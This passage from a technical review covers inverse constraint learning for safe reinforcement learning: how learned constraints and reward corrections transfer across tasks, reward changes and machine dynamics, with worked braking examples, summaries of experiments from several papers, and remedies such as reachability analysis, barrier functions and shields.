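They check the condition on a 2-by-5 grid with a discount factor of 0.7. In the source task, a correction of −3 gives the forbidden move a value of 1.9 and the safe move a value of 2.401, a margin of about 0.5. In the target task, they double the reward at the goal from 10 to 20 and make movement partly random in four cells along the safe route. The forbidden move is then worth 6.8 and the safe one 4.046. Doubling the reward would have made the forbidden move worth more even without the random movement, since the safe move would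 have been worth only 4.802. Under a hard constraint, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* provides independent evidence by comparing CoCoRL with methods that learn a penalty. In the driving simulator, combining the learned penalty with a new reward made violations much more frequent. Lindner and colleagues think the likely cause is that the penalty was no longer the right size. The cars usually avoided crashes, because crashes also reduced their reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward.

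Users might still be able to correct these failures by choosing λ again. In the two-path example, a weight of 2 would raise the penalty to 3 and make the safe path best again. But the user needs a limit on the learned cost to tell whether λ is large enough. Yue and colleagues left the correction at its learned size, so their experiments do not test whether choosing λ again would help.

### What a hard constraint guarantees

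Yue and colleagues work with the whole set of feasible cost functions, meaning all those that fit the demonstrations. They compare each action with what the expert does in the same state. The advantage of an action is the extra reward from taking it once and then following the expert, compared with following the expert from the start. A cost function is feasible if it meets these conditions:

- An action that the expert takes adds no cost beyond what the expert's policy incurs anyway.
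- An action that the expert never takes, but that has a positive advantage, adds cost. Otherwise the expert would have taken it.
- An action that the expert never takes and that has no advantage adds no cost.

In the two-path example, the step into the forbidden state must have a positive cost, but the size of that cost does not matter, because under a hard constraint no policy may incur any cost. Similarly, the network of Zhang and colleagues uses only the sign of its output, and forbids a state and action when that output is above zero.

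The safety lemma of Yue and colleagues follows from the second condition. It concerns actions that, in both environments, violate the constraint and have a positive advantage. If the program has estimated the cost accurately enough, every such action has a positive cost, so a hard constraint rules it out in the target environment, even if the reward is higher or the dynamics differ.

The lemma requires these two sets of violating actions to overlap, and it covers only the actions in both. It does not cover a forbidden action that offered no extra reward in the source, such as the diagonal move that Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed, because a feasible cost function does not mark such an action.

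Yue and colleagues compared the correction with the explicit cost function on four 7-by-7 grids. The reward at the goal rose from 1 in each source environment to 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the targets, and the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. In the source environments, the correction produced good policies after fewer iterations. In the targets, it led to violations, whereas with the explicit cost function violations fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's. The forbidden cells stayed in the same places, so these tests don't show how either approach handles new layouts.

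They also tested a simulated two-legged robot, Half-Cheetah, that had to stay out of a region behind its starting point. For the target, they multiplied the rewards by 1.1 and added noise to the robot's observations. The correction again learned faster in the source but failed to prevent violations in the target, where the explicit cost function did better. Because they made both changes at once, the test does not show how much of the failure came from the change in reward.

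### The weaker result for soft constraints

A soft constraint allows some cost, so the size of the learned cost matters again. Yue and colleagues give an example, simplified here by omitting discounting, which scales all the figures equally. Entering a certain cell has a true cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.8. An expert who avoids the cell shows only that its cost exceeds 0.8, so the program may learn a cost of 0.85. In the target, a robot that tries to enter the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The program calculates an expected cost of 0.765 and permits the attempt, but the true expected cost is 0.9, which is above the limit.

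An explicit cost function still has an advantage over a correction, because changing only the reward does not change any policy's cost. On one of the grids, Yue and colleagues set a limit of 0.015 and raised the goal reward from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The correction became unsafe when the reward reached 1.6, while the learned cost function remained safe throughout. They also prove that the guarantee holds for soft constraints if the dynamics stay the same and the best policies in the source are still the best in the target.

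Lindner and colleagues identify, in two proofs, another problem with using corrections for soft constraints. Suppose a shortcut adds 1 unit of reward and has a cost of 1, and the average cost per run may not exceed 0.5. The best permitted policy takes the shortcut half the time. With a penalty below 1, however, the best policy always takes it, and with a penalty above 1, the best policy never does. At exactly 1, every mixture is equally good, including the unsafe policy of always taking the shortcut, so a penalty cannot guarantee the right frequency.

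Suppose the same shortcut is worth 3 in a second task. The best permitted policy again takes it half the time, so the penalty would have to be exactly 3 in this task and 1 in the first. No single penalty can explain both experts' behavior, even though they follow the same constraint and the program is given both rewards.

### Lost reward and the amount of data

A transferred constraint may be safe but still forbid useful actions. Yue and colleagues bound the resulting loss of reward when the true constraint is the same in both environments. They also assume that policies visit every safe state at some minimum rate.

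Part of the bound depends on the error in the learned cost function and the difference between the two dynamics. Some errors in a cost function do not change which behaviour is best under one environment's dynamics, but may do so under another's. Yue and colleagues measure the difference between the dynamics as an angle, which is zero if the same errors are harmless in both environments. As the dynamics diverge, the angle and this part of the bound both grow. A more accurate cost function can therefore be transferred across a larger change in dynamics.

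The rest of the bound reflects the loss the learned constraint would cause with the new reward even under the old dynamics. The bound is useful for identifying these causes but not for predicting the loss, because with four actions and γ = 0.9, one of its constants includes a factor of 4¹², or about 17 million.

The explicit cost function also needs more data, at least according to the known bounds. Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, R the largest reward and d the permitted error. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples is at most of the order of

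reward correction:  4γ² R² S A / ((1 − γ)⁴ d²)

explicit cost function:  γ² σ² S A / ((1 − γ)⁶ d²)

The second formula has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and about 11 at γ = 0.7, the value used in the grid tests. The factor arises because the program must estimate each action's advantage before deciding which actions to forbid. The quantity σ also varies between problems, and is large when some action is only slightly better or worse than the expert's.

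Both formulas are upper bounds, so they do not prove that learning a cost function takes 100 times as much data. They also assume that the program can sample any state and action, which is rarely possible with a physical machine. The experiments support the claim that learning a cost function takes more data, but not the size of the difference.

### Learning the task reward and the constraint together

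The methods compared so far require someone to supply the task reward. Jang, Song and Park (2023) relax this requirement in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*. Their method, transferable constraint learning (TCL), needs only a list of features that the task reward may depend on. For a robot carrying a tray, they listed the positions of the tray and the goal.

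Behaviour alone cannot settle how to divide the total reward. In the two-path example, a program might infer total scores of 0.5 for the unsafe path and 1 for the safe one. These fit task rewards of 2 and 1 with a penalty of 1.5, but they also fit a task that pays 0.5 and 1 with no constraint at all. TCL chooses by attributing as much of the behaviour as possible to the task:

1. Infer a total reward r, and a policy π that reproduces the demonstrations.
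2. Among the task rewards that the listed features allow, find the reward r_p whose policy π_p is closest to π.
3. Treat the remainder, r_c = r − r_p, as the constraint, with −r_c as the cost.

The program updates all of these together during training. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states that π visits:

D(π_p ‖ π) = Σₐ π_p(a | s) log( π_p(a | s) / π(a | s) )

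The divergence between two policies is zero when they choose every action equally often. Jang and colleagues describe their aim as maximising the divergence between the task policy and the constraint policy. They pursue this indirectly, with a formula that minimises the divergence between the task policy and the complete policy. When the task reward explains more of the behaviour, less of the task should remain in the constraint.

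For a new task, TCL discards r_p, adds the new task reward and chooses λ again. This is close to how Hugessen and colleagues propose to reuse a correction. TCL sets the limit needed to choose λ at the highest cost found anywhere in the demonstrations, so that everything the demonstrator did remains permitted. However, a single unusual moment in the demonstrations can loosen the limit.

Jang and colleagues tested TCL on three simulated tasks, with 32 demonstrations for each:

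- Carrying an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The 6,000 test cases varied the object and, in half of them, also drew the start and goal at random.
- Following a wall at a distance between 0.1 and 0.15 units, on 100 new curved walls.
- Wiping a surface while pressing hard enough, on 100 new curves.

In the new environments, TCL had the lowest violation rate of the six methods compared and usually reached the goal. The abstract reports success rates up to 72% higher than the next best method's. That figure is the largest gap in the simulated tray task, where the robot had to carry objects not seen in the demonstrations. The next best method there was that of Anwar and colleagues, and TCL's highest success rate was 89.1%. When the start and goal resembled the demonstrations, several other methods performed about equally well, but their success rates fell sharply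 with new objects.

Another test supports the explanation that TCL separates the constraint from the original task better than other methods do. In 100 simulated environments where the robot had to reach a point, Jang and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned constraints and the true task reward. It was near zero for TCL and high for the other methods, whose constraints still contained parts of the original task.

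TCL was also tested on a real robot arm. The arm learned from 16 demonstrations to carry a bar-shaped object, then carried a T-shaped one without tilting it far. In a second trial, it moved a ball along a new curved wall, using a policy trained in simulation. The demonstrations came from policies trained on hand-written constraints, not from people, and the real trials did not include the competing methods. The trials show that TCL can work on a physical robot, but not how often it succeeds or whether it outperforms the other methods there. *ILCL* later used TCL as a baseline for constraints on the order of events.

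### How task preferences get into the constraint

TCL depends on the list of task features. Suppose a demonstrator carries the tray slowly because they are in no hurry. If the listed features cannot express that preference, the program may treat high speed as a violation, and the robot will then be too cautious in an urgent task. Methods that take the task reward as given have the same problem with anything the reward omits.

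A list that is too broad can be more dangerous. If it includes the object's tilt, the rule to keep the object upright may become part of the task reward. TCL then discards the rule along with the old task reward, and the new policy may drop the object.

Demonstrations of several tasks can help, because a single shared constraint, as in Kim and colleagues' method, has to fit all of them. Shah and colleagues infer each expert's preferences as well as the shared constraint. But variety does not help much if most of the data reflect the same preference. Lin and Brown show this for people who choose between two trajectories, using a model in which each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a large safety penalty that everyone shares.

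Lin and Brown prove that a single reward learned from unlimited comparisons ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. But if one group's share of the data exceeds a certain threshold, which is at least half, the learned reward ranks all trajectories, including the safe ones, exactly as that group does. Adding this reward to a new task therefore adds that group's goal along with the shared safety rule.

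They tested this on six simulated control problems, and the table shows averages over all six. A reward of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 1 to a method given the true safety rule. A cost of 1 corresponds to a policy trained only on the new task.

| What the program added to the new task | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from mixed preferences, with equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
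| Reward learned from comparisons based only on safety | 1.04 | 0.01 |

Adding a learned reward worked well when the comparisons concerned only safety, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from comparisons that mix safety with other preferences. Changing the weight on the learned reward did not solve this problem. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, a low weight left many tasks unsafe. A high weight made the tasks safe, but the policy did well only on those that matched the majority's preference.

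Lin and Brown's alternative learns a range of behaviours that different people prefer, all of which should be safe, and then trains a policy to switch between them for the new task, without separating the constraint from the original reward. The two versions of this method averaged rewards of 0.93 and 0.92, with costs of 0.03 and 0.02, and remained reliable when one group dominated the data. The new policy can use only the learned behaviours, so it may be unable to do a task that needs a different kind of movement. Safety also depends on the quality of the preference comparisons, and violations increased as Lin and Brown randomly reversed more of them.

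## Moving a constraint to a system that moves differently

A constraint that fits the system it was learned on can be wrong for another, even if the learning algorithm has separated it perfectly from the original task. Careful demonstrators avoid harm, but they also avoid every situation from which they could no longer prevent it. For a car, those situations depend on the brakes, the steering and the ground, because a car takes longer to stop on ice than on dry asphalt.

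### The failure set and the backward reachable tube

Control engineers have a name for each of these sets of states. The failure set, F, contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as a car touching a wall. The backward reachable tube contains F and also every state from which the machine can no longer be sure of staying out of F:

safe set = { s : some control policy keeps the machine out of F forever, whatever the disturbance }

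backward reachable tube = all states outside the safe set

A disturbance is an influence the machine does not control, such as wind. The failure set depends only on where the wall is, while the tube also depends on the machine's controls and the disturbances.

A car driving straight at a wall at speed v, with maximum braking b, needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 10 m/s, that is 6.25 m for a car that brakes at 8 m/s² and 12.5 m for one that brakes at 4 m/s².

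| Distance to the wall at 10 m/s | Braking at 8 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | cannot stop in time | cannot stop in time |
| 10 m | can stop | cannot stop in time |
| 15 m | can stop | can stop |

Both cars have the same failure set, but the second has the larger backward reachable tube. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* shows that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the tube of the system that gave the demonstrations rather than the failure set.

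### Why safe demonstrations cannot tell them apart

The proof rests on two observations:

- A demonstrator who is sure to stay out of F never enters the tube, because from there nothing would guarantee staying out of F.
- A demonstrator who stays out of the tube also stays out of F, because F is part of the tube.

The rules "stay out of F" and "stay out of the tube" therefore permit exactly the same policies, so the best policy is the same under both for any reward. Additional safe demonstrations with the same machine cannot show which rule the demonstrator has in mind.

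The program ends up with the larger set because of how it learns. In the version that Qadri and colleagues analyse, it first trains a policy without any constraint, but with enough randomness to visit every state sometimes. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. The ideal classifier gives each state the score

c(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

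where ρ measures how often each of them visits the state. The expert never visits the tube, so the score is infinite everywhere in it. The score is finite everywhere else, provided the expert visits every safe state at least occasionally.

This proviso is the assumption of full coverage, which holds in the proof because the expert also acts with some randomness. With several tasks, it is enough if the demonstrations together cover all safe states. The proof also assumes a solver that finds the best policy and the best classifier without error. If coverage is incomplete, the program may also mark unvisited safe states as unsafe, which makes the learned set larger than the tube.

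A less obvious assumption is that disturbances are always worst-case. A driver who counts on light wind can cross part of the tube unharmed, and those states then look safe in the recording.

Learning the tube helps on the original machine because it rules out states from which failure is unavoidable, so a program should need fewer trials to find a good policy. Qadri and colleagues compare the failure set to a reward and the tube to a value function, which scores states by what will follow from them. A value function makes planning easier but is harder to reuse because it depends on the dynamics.

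### The experiment with two simulated cars

To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. Both had a basic forward speed of 0.6, and a disturbance could push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For the less agile car, both limits were 0.7.

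The agile car can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest diagonal disturbance, which is about 0.85. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so a disturbance can push it into an obstacle it is trying to back away from.

Policies trained with knowledge of the obstacle produced the demonstrations, which covered about 200 tasks with different starts and goals. The program then used the multi-task game of Kim and colleagues to learn a constraint for each car. For comparison, a numerical solver computed the true tubes by dividing the possible positions and headings into 8 million cells.

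The learned sets resembled the true tubes, and the less agile car's set extended farther beyond the obstacle. The classification scores, averaged over three random seeds, may not measure how well the learned sets match the tubes, because the plot's caption describes them as a comparison with the failure set. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage. More tasks would have taken a lot of computation, because the program has to train a policy for each one.

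The result also suggests that the difference is easy to miss because earlier experiments commonly used agile simulated machines, whose tubes nearly match their failure sets.

### From strong brakes to weak brakes

Suppose a program learns the constraint from the car that brakes at 8 m/s². If d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed, the learned constraint forbids all states with d < v²/16. Someone then uses this constraint on the car that brakes at 4 m/s², which needs v²/8 metres to stop. At 10 m/s, the constraint permits distances down to 6.25 m, but this car needs 12.5 m to stop.

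Whether this is dangerous depends on how the target car uses the constraint. A planner that looks far enough ahead can still rely on it. If the car brakes fully from 10 m/s at 12 m from the wall, it is still moving at 2.8 m/s half a metre from the wall, where it enters the forbidden set. The planner predicts that even full braking leads to this violation, so it never lets the car get into this situation. From 12.5 m, full braking stops the car just in time to avoid a violation. Planning with the smaller set therefore produces the correct limit for the weaker brakes.

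The same set is unsafe if a program checks only the next step. For a car moving at a steady 10 m/s, the check does not fail until the car is about 6.25 m from the wall. Even if the car then brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

Looking one second ahead is not enough either. After one second of full braking from 12 m away, the car is 4 m from the wall and still moving at 6 m/s. The learned constraint permits this state because it requires only 2.25 m at that speed. The weaker brakes need 2.5 seconds to stop the car from 10 m/s, so the planner has to look at least that far ahead.

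### From weak brakes to strong brakes

Transferring the constraint in the opposite direction is safe but over-conservative. A constraint learned from the car with weak brakes forbids all states with d < v²/8. The car with strong brakes could safely drive at 10 m/s until it is 6.25 m from the wall, but under this constraint it has to start slowing down at 12.5 m. At any given distance, the constraint limits it to 71% of its maximum safe speed.

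Looking farther ahead does not help, because the constraint forbids states that are safe for this car. If a task requires the car to start in one of those states, no policy can satisfy the constraint.

### A moderately agile source and a less agile target

Qadri and colleagues conclude that a constraint transferred to a more agile machine is over-conservative, unless the source machine is so agile that its tube equals the failure set. They derive this from the way the tubes are nested, without training policies on a second machine. The braking example is consistent with their conclusion.

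Their third conclusion is about a moderately agile source and a less agile target. They expect the target to be over-conservative too, because it must avoid both the source's tube and every state from which it could not avoid that tube. The following argument, which is not in their paper, leads to a different answer. It assumes that the target can do only what the source can do, and that both face the same disturbances.

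1. From a state in the source's tube, the source cannot be sure of avoiding failure. The target has no additional options, so it cannot be sure either. The source's tube therefore lies inside the target's tube.
2. A target that is sure to stay out of F never enters its own tube, and therefore never enters the source's tube.
3. A target that stays out of the source's tube stays out of F, because F is part of that tube.

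Avoiding the source's tube therefore permits the same policies on the target as avoiding F. Qadri and colleagues are right that the states from which the target cannot avoid the source's tube include all of the target's own tube, and under these assumptions the two sets are equal. In the braking example, for instance, planning with the stronger car's tube gave a limit of exactly 12.5 m for the weaker one.

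The same reasoning works for any forbidden set that contains F and lies inside the target's tube. This test is more useful than comparing agility alone, because in many pairs of machines neither is clearly more agile. A heavy truck may brake less well than a small car but be less affected by wind, and another vehicle may have weak brakes but sharp steering. Each can escape from some states that the small car could not, so using the small car's tube may make either vehicle over-conservative. Incomplete coverage can also make the target over-conservative, because the learned set may then extend beyond the target's tube.

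### Intersecting constraints or recomputing the tube

To get closer to the failure set, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting sets of demonstrations under several different dynamics, learning a constraint from each set, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. They have not tested this method.

For the two cars, the intersection is the tube of the car with strong brakes. The intersection shrinks more if the machines have different strengths, such as good brakes in one and quick steering in another. Even then, it will usually be larger than the failure set, because no real car can avoid hitting a wall 10 cm ahead at 10 m/s.

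Intersecting removes a mistaken prohibition if at least one other constraint correctly permits the state, but it also removes the prohibition on a dangerous state if even one constraint wrongly permits it.

If the failure set and the target's dynamics are known, a program can compute the target's tube directly. The standard method is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Let h(s) be the distance from state s to the failure set, negative inside it. The program computes

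V(s) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest h that the machine ever reaches from s

The computation starts with V = h and works backward in time, lowering the value wherever no control can keep the machine from getting closer to failure. When the values stop changing, the states with negative V form the tube.

The program does not need to recover the failure set F exactly, because any set that contains F and lies inside the target's tube gives the same result. For example, it can start from a tube learned on a more agile machine.

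If the source is less agile, the learned set has to shrink first. In the braking example, the part of the learned set with v = 0 directly shows where the wall is, because a stationary car is in danger only if it already touches the wall. This works only if the demonstrations include cars that stop close to the wall.

The main practical obstacle is the size of the calculation. With 200 grid points per dimension, a three-dimensional state requires 8 million cells and a six-dimensional state requires 64 trillion.

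### Fitting a barrier function to the learned constraint

A control barrier function avoids this large grid and can serve as the basis of a safety filter. It assigns a number B(x) to each state x, positive where the machine is safe and negative where it is not. The filter permits an action only if

dB/dt ≥ −α B(x)

where α is a positive constant. B may fall quickly while it is large, but at the boundary, where B = 0, it may not fall at all. Among the permitted actions, the filter picks the one closest to what the ordinary controller proposed.

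B = d − v²/16 is a suitable barrier function for the car with strong brakes. On the car with weak brakes, this B falls at v/2 metres per second even under full braking, so the filter has no permitted action at the boundary. A barrier function depends on the dynamics, as the tube does, so a new machine needs a new barrier function.

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, fit such a function without a hand-written constraint. They need expert demonstrations, the dynamics, and a reference controller that can do the task but ignores safety. The full procedure repeats three steps:

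1. Simulate the reference controller and use the learned constraint to label the states it visits as safe or unsafe.
2. Train a neural network B on these labels and on the condition above.
3. Simulate the controller with the filter switched on, and retrain the constraint to distinguish the resulting trajectories from the expert's.

They compared the result with a barrier function trained on the true labels. Each cell in the table gives the collision rate followed by the rate at which the machine reached its goal.

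| System | Labels from the learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0%, 80.6% | 0.0%, 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2%, 99.8% | 0.6%, 99.4% |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8%, 97.6% | 0.3%, 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1%, 77.2% | 1.5%, 98.0% |

The learned labels worked almost as well as the true ones except on the quadrotor, a small drone that had to avoid the ground. Part of that gap came from a shortcut that made training faster by searching a coarse grid of actions and fitting B only once, at the end. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3%. Two earlier methods that learn barrier functions from demonstrations had collision rates of 65.7% and 75.0% on the quadrotor.

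The reference controller serves the same purpose as a known reward in other methods. If the expert departs from it for reasons unrelated to safety, the program treats safe states as forbidden because the expert skipped them. The results also depend on the score above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai set this threshold separately for each system, at values between 0.3 and 0.6.

All four tests used the filter on the system that supplied the demonstrations. Moving it to another machine would require relabeling as unsafe every state from which that machine cannot avoid the forbidden set, then retraining B with the new dynamics. For a car with weaker brakes, for example, the old constraint would label some of those states as safe.

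### Inferring the constraint against an opponent

Another approach accounts for unknown dynamics while learning the constraint. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification*, show that a difference between the training and deployment environments can make an inferred constraint unreliable enough to cause unsafe movements. Their algorithm adds an opponent policy whose interference represents errors in the assumed dynamics. It trains a second policy to cope with this opponent and adjusts the constraint until the second policy's behaviour matches the demonstrations.

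Researchers had already used a similar idea for rewards. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) describes a method that trains a policy against adversarial changes in the learner's environment, so that it performs better when the expert's dynamics differ from the learner's.

Xu and Liu's algorithm does not need a known cost function, and they tested it in discrete and continuous environments. The protection can cover only differences that the opponent can imitate. For example, an opponent that interferes with the car's controls can imitate weak brakes but not a new obstacle.

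### Training for unknown dynamics with a known cost

Other methods take the cost function as given and concentrate on keeping a policy safe when the dynamics change. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, first train a policy called the guide in a controlled environment. The guide gets no task reward, only a bonus for moving around and a limit on its cost. In one version of the training, an opponent tries to raise the cost by interfering with the guide's actions:

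executed action = (1 − α) · guide's action + α · opponent's action

Suppose a car can both brake and accelerate at 8 m/s². If α is 0.25 and the opponent always accelerates fully, the guide's full braking slows the car at only 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 8 = 4 m/s². A guide that stays safe against this opponent has therefore been trained for a car that brakes half as hard.

In the target environment, a second policy, the student, learns the actual task. As soon as a step incurs a cost, the guide takes over for the rest of the run. This suits a soft constraint with many small costs, but if the first cost is a serious collision, the guide acts too late to prevent it.

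Zubia and colleagues prove that a guide remains safe in the target if it is safe under all dynamics within a distance δ of the source's dynamics. The source's cost limit must be at least as strict as the target's, both systems must have the same actions, and the target's states must map to the source's without losing information relevant to safety. The researchers choose δ large enough to include every dynamics the target might have, but they don't show how large that is. A formula linking α to δ exists only for special cases.

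If δ is very large, there may be no policy that is safe under all those dynamics, or the only safe policy may be to do nothing. In the experiments, guides trained with interference tended to have lower worst-case costs without losing overall performance. Some achieved completely safe transfers in challenging environments, but guides trained without interference did not.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the move from a simulator to a real robot. Domain randomisation, a common technique for this, trains one policy across many simulated versions of the dynamics and limits how unsafe it is on average. A policy can meet that limit and still be unsafe in some versions. Suppose nine of ten simulated cars have strong brakes and one has weak brakes, and a policy crashes only the car with weak brakes, on every run. It averages 0.1 crashes per run, which meets a limit of 0.1, but it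 will crash every time if the real car has weak brakes.

Yarden As and colleagues bound the amount by which the simulator can underestimate the cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) · average mismatch

The mismatch measures how far the simulated next states are from the real ones, and L measures how sharply the expected future cost changes between nearby states. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the fraction γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even small mismatches matter.

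The mismatch is unknown before the robot runs in the real world. SPiDR therefore predicts the next state with several simulated dynamics and adds λ times the sum of the predictions' variances to the cost. For the two cars, the predictions match while the car coasts but differ when it brakes. A policy can lower this penalty by approaching the wall slowly enough that it never needs to brake hard.

A policy that meets the limit with this penalty is provably safe on the real robot, as long as the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the mismatch. Whether the penalty is large enough depends on λ and on how close the real dynamics are to the simulated ones. In the experiments, SPiDR satisfied the safety constraints on two real robots without training on them. The penalty may also make the policy avoid places that are safe in reality but uncertain in the simulator.

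### Shields that estimate the dynamics while running

A policy prepared for every possible machine is cautious even on one with good brakes. A shield, a kind of safety filter, can instead estimate the dynamics during operation and adjust. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for robots whose mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity are unknown.

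Their program learns a set of basic movement functions g₁ to g_k in advance, and predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

While the robot moves, the program chooses the weights b that best fit the latest observations. The shield then works as follows:

1. If the robot is far from any danger, let the policy act freely.
2. Otherwise, take several candidate actions from the policy and predict where each would lead.
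3. Calculate the safety margin of each predicted state, such as its distance from an obstacle, and subtract an allowance for prediction errors. The allowance comes from the size of recent errors.
4. Choose one of the actions with the highest remaining margins. If no margin is positive, take the least bad action.

If the allowance covers the prediction error with probability 1 − δ, the share of steps that violate the constraint is at most δ + ε(1 − δ), where ε, between 0 and 1, accounts for the risk that no safe action is available. Kwon and colleagues set δ to 2%, so at most 2% of steps violate the constraint if a safe action always exists. With ε = 5%, the limit rises to 6.9%.

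They trained on simulated robots whose physical parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7, then tested on values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with more obstacles. Across three random seeds and eight combinations of robot and task, the shield and a training term that discourages unsafe actions together consistently balanced low violation rates with high rewards, even though several competing methods received the true parameters. The shield checked actions 7% to 29% of the time, and runs took 5% to 45% longer.

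The shield usually predicts only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors grow with each step. As in the wall example, this is a problem for a car with weak brakes. If the safety margin is the distance to the wall, the shield may react too late for any safe action, even if it has estimated the brakes correctly. It needs a margin that accounts for stopping distance, so the shield depends on the target's tube.

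### Which remedy suits which target

The remedies differ in what a user has to know about the constraint and the target machine.

| Remedy | Known cost function needed? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intersecting constraints (proposal) | No | Demonstrations from several different machines |
| Recomputing the tube | No, if a suitable learned set is available | The target's dynamics and the limits of its disturbances |
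| Barrier function of Yang and Sibai | No | The dynamics and a reference controller |
| Opponent of Xu and Liu | No | An opponent able to imitate the mismatch |
| Guide of Zubia and colleagues | Yes | A target within the range of dynamics that the guide can handle |
| SPiDR | Yes | A simulator whose range comes close to the real dynamics |
| Shield of Kwon and colleagues | Yes | Earlier recordings of movement under varied dynamics |

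A user who has only a learned constraint could use it as the known cost, for instance by assigning a cost of 1 to every forbidden state and 0 to all others. This is reasonable if the target is less agile than the source. The guide and SPiDR train policies on the total cost over time, which gives the policies the look-ahead they need when the learned set is smaller. The shield would need a graded safety margin instead of a cost of 0 or 1. It would also need the target's tube, because it looks only a few steps ahead.

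If the target is more agile, none of the three methods that need a known cost can remove the unnecessary prohibitions. A car with strong brakes that inherits a constraint from one with weak brakes already drives at 71% of its safe speed near the wall, and a penalty for uncertain dynamics would slow it further. The prohibitions must be removed from the constraint itself, which intersection may do if one of the source machines is agile enough. Qadri and colleagues also suggest stating the constraint over features that do not depend on the dynamics.

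## Stating the constraint in features shared by both environments

A learned constraint can become wrong in the target environment because the machine moves differently or the layout is different. It is more likely to stay correct if it is stated in terms of features, which are measured properties of a situation, such as the slope of the ground or the distance to the nearest person. Features that keep their meaning when the layout, task or machine changes provide an environment-agnostic representation of the constraint.

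### Avoiding a cell or avoiding lava

On the maps below, a robot walks from S to G in as few moves as possible, and L marks lava. On the source map, the lava is in cell (3,4), meaning column 3, row 4.

```
        Source map                New map
      1   2   3   4             1   2   3   4
1     .   .   .   .       1     .   .   .   .
2     .   .   .   .       2     S   L   .   G
3     .   .   .   .       3     .   .   .   .
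4     S   .   L   G       4     .   .   .   .
```

Suppose a program infers that the demonstrator avoids cell (3,4). It could store this as "avoid cell (3,4)" or as "avoid lava", and both rules fit the source map equally well. On the new map, a robot that avoids cell (3,4) takes the straight route along row 2 and walks into the lava. It would also avoid (3,4) in later tasks, although that cell is now safe. A robot that avoids lava goes around it in five moves.

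Many methods write a constraint over features as a weighted sum:

c(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a)

Here φ₁ to φ_k are the features of a state and action, and the program learns the weights w₁ to w_k from the demonstrations. "Avoid lava" needs one feature, which is 1 if a move ends on lava and 0 otherwise. "Avoid cell (3,4)" needs a separate feature for each of the 16 cells, and only the feature for (3,4) gets a positive weight. To transfer the constraint, the program keeps the weights and recomputes the features in the target environment.

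This works under three conditions:

- The machine can measure the features in both environments. A constraint on ground temperature is useless to a robot without a heat sensor.
- The features capture everything that makes a situation unsafe. If the new map also has thin ice, a lava feature will not keep the robot off it.
- The feature values in the target lie within the range seen in the source. A program that has only seen slopes of up to 10 degrees has no evidence about slopes of 30 degrees.

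If the features capture all the danger, the true cost is the same function of them in both environments. A learned function that is correct for every feature value in the source is then also correct for those values in the target. Outside that range, the program must either assume something, such as that steeper ground is always more dangerous, or forbid everything, as CoCoRL does.

### A gap in metres or in seconds

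The choice of feature can matter even when both candidates are easy to measure. Suppose a program learns from cars that drive through a town at 10 m/s and stay at least 20 m behind the car ahead. It could store the constraint as a minimum distance of 20 m or as a minimum time gap of 2 seconds, the time a car takes to cover 20 m at that speed.

| Speed | Time gap at a distance of 20 m | Distance at a time gap of 2 s |
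|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2 s | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 1 s | 40 m |
| 40 m/s | 0.5 s | 80 m |

At 40 m/s, a driver who takes a second to react covers 40 m before braking, so a gap of 20 m is far too short. If both cars brake equally hard, the car behind needs only the distance it covers before its driver reacts. This distance is proportional to speed, so a fixed time gap transfers across speeds better than a fixed distance does. The recordings from the town cannot distinguish the two rules, because a 20 m gap and a 2 s gap are identical at 10 m/s, but recordings at a second speed would.

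A time gap still doesn't account for the road surface. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the driver behind takes a second to react, and the car behind brakes 20% less hard than the one ahead. The car behind needs a gap of 20 m for the reaction, plus the difference between the two braking distances. That is 26.25 m on a dry road, where the cars brake at 6.4 and 8 m/s², and 32.5 m on a wet road that halves both decelerations. The learned gap of 2 seconds, or 40 m at this speed, is enough in both cases, but on ice that reduces the decelerations to a tenth of their dry values, the car needs 82.5 m.

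A better feature would be the gap divided by the distance the car needs to avoid a collision. But calculating it requires data on how well the target car brakes on the current surface, so the feature now depends on the dynamics, even though the constraint no longer does.

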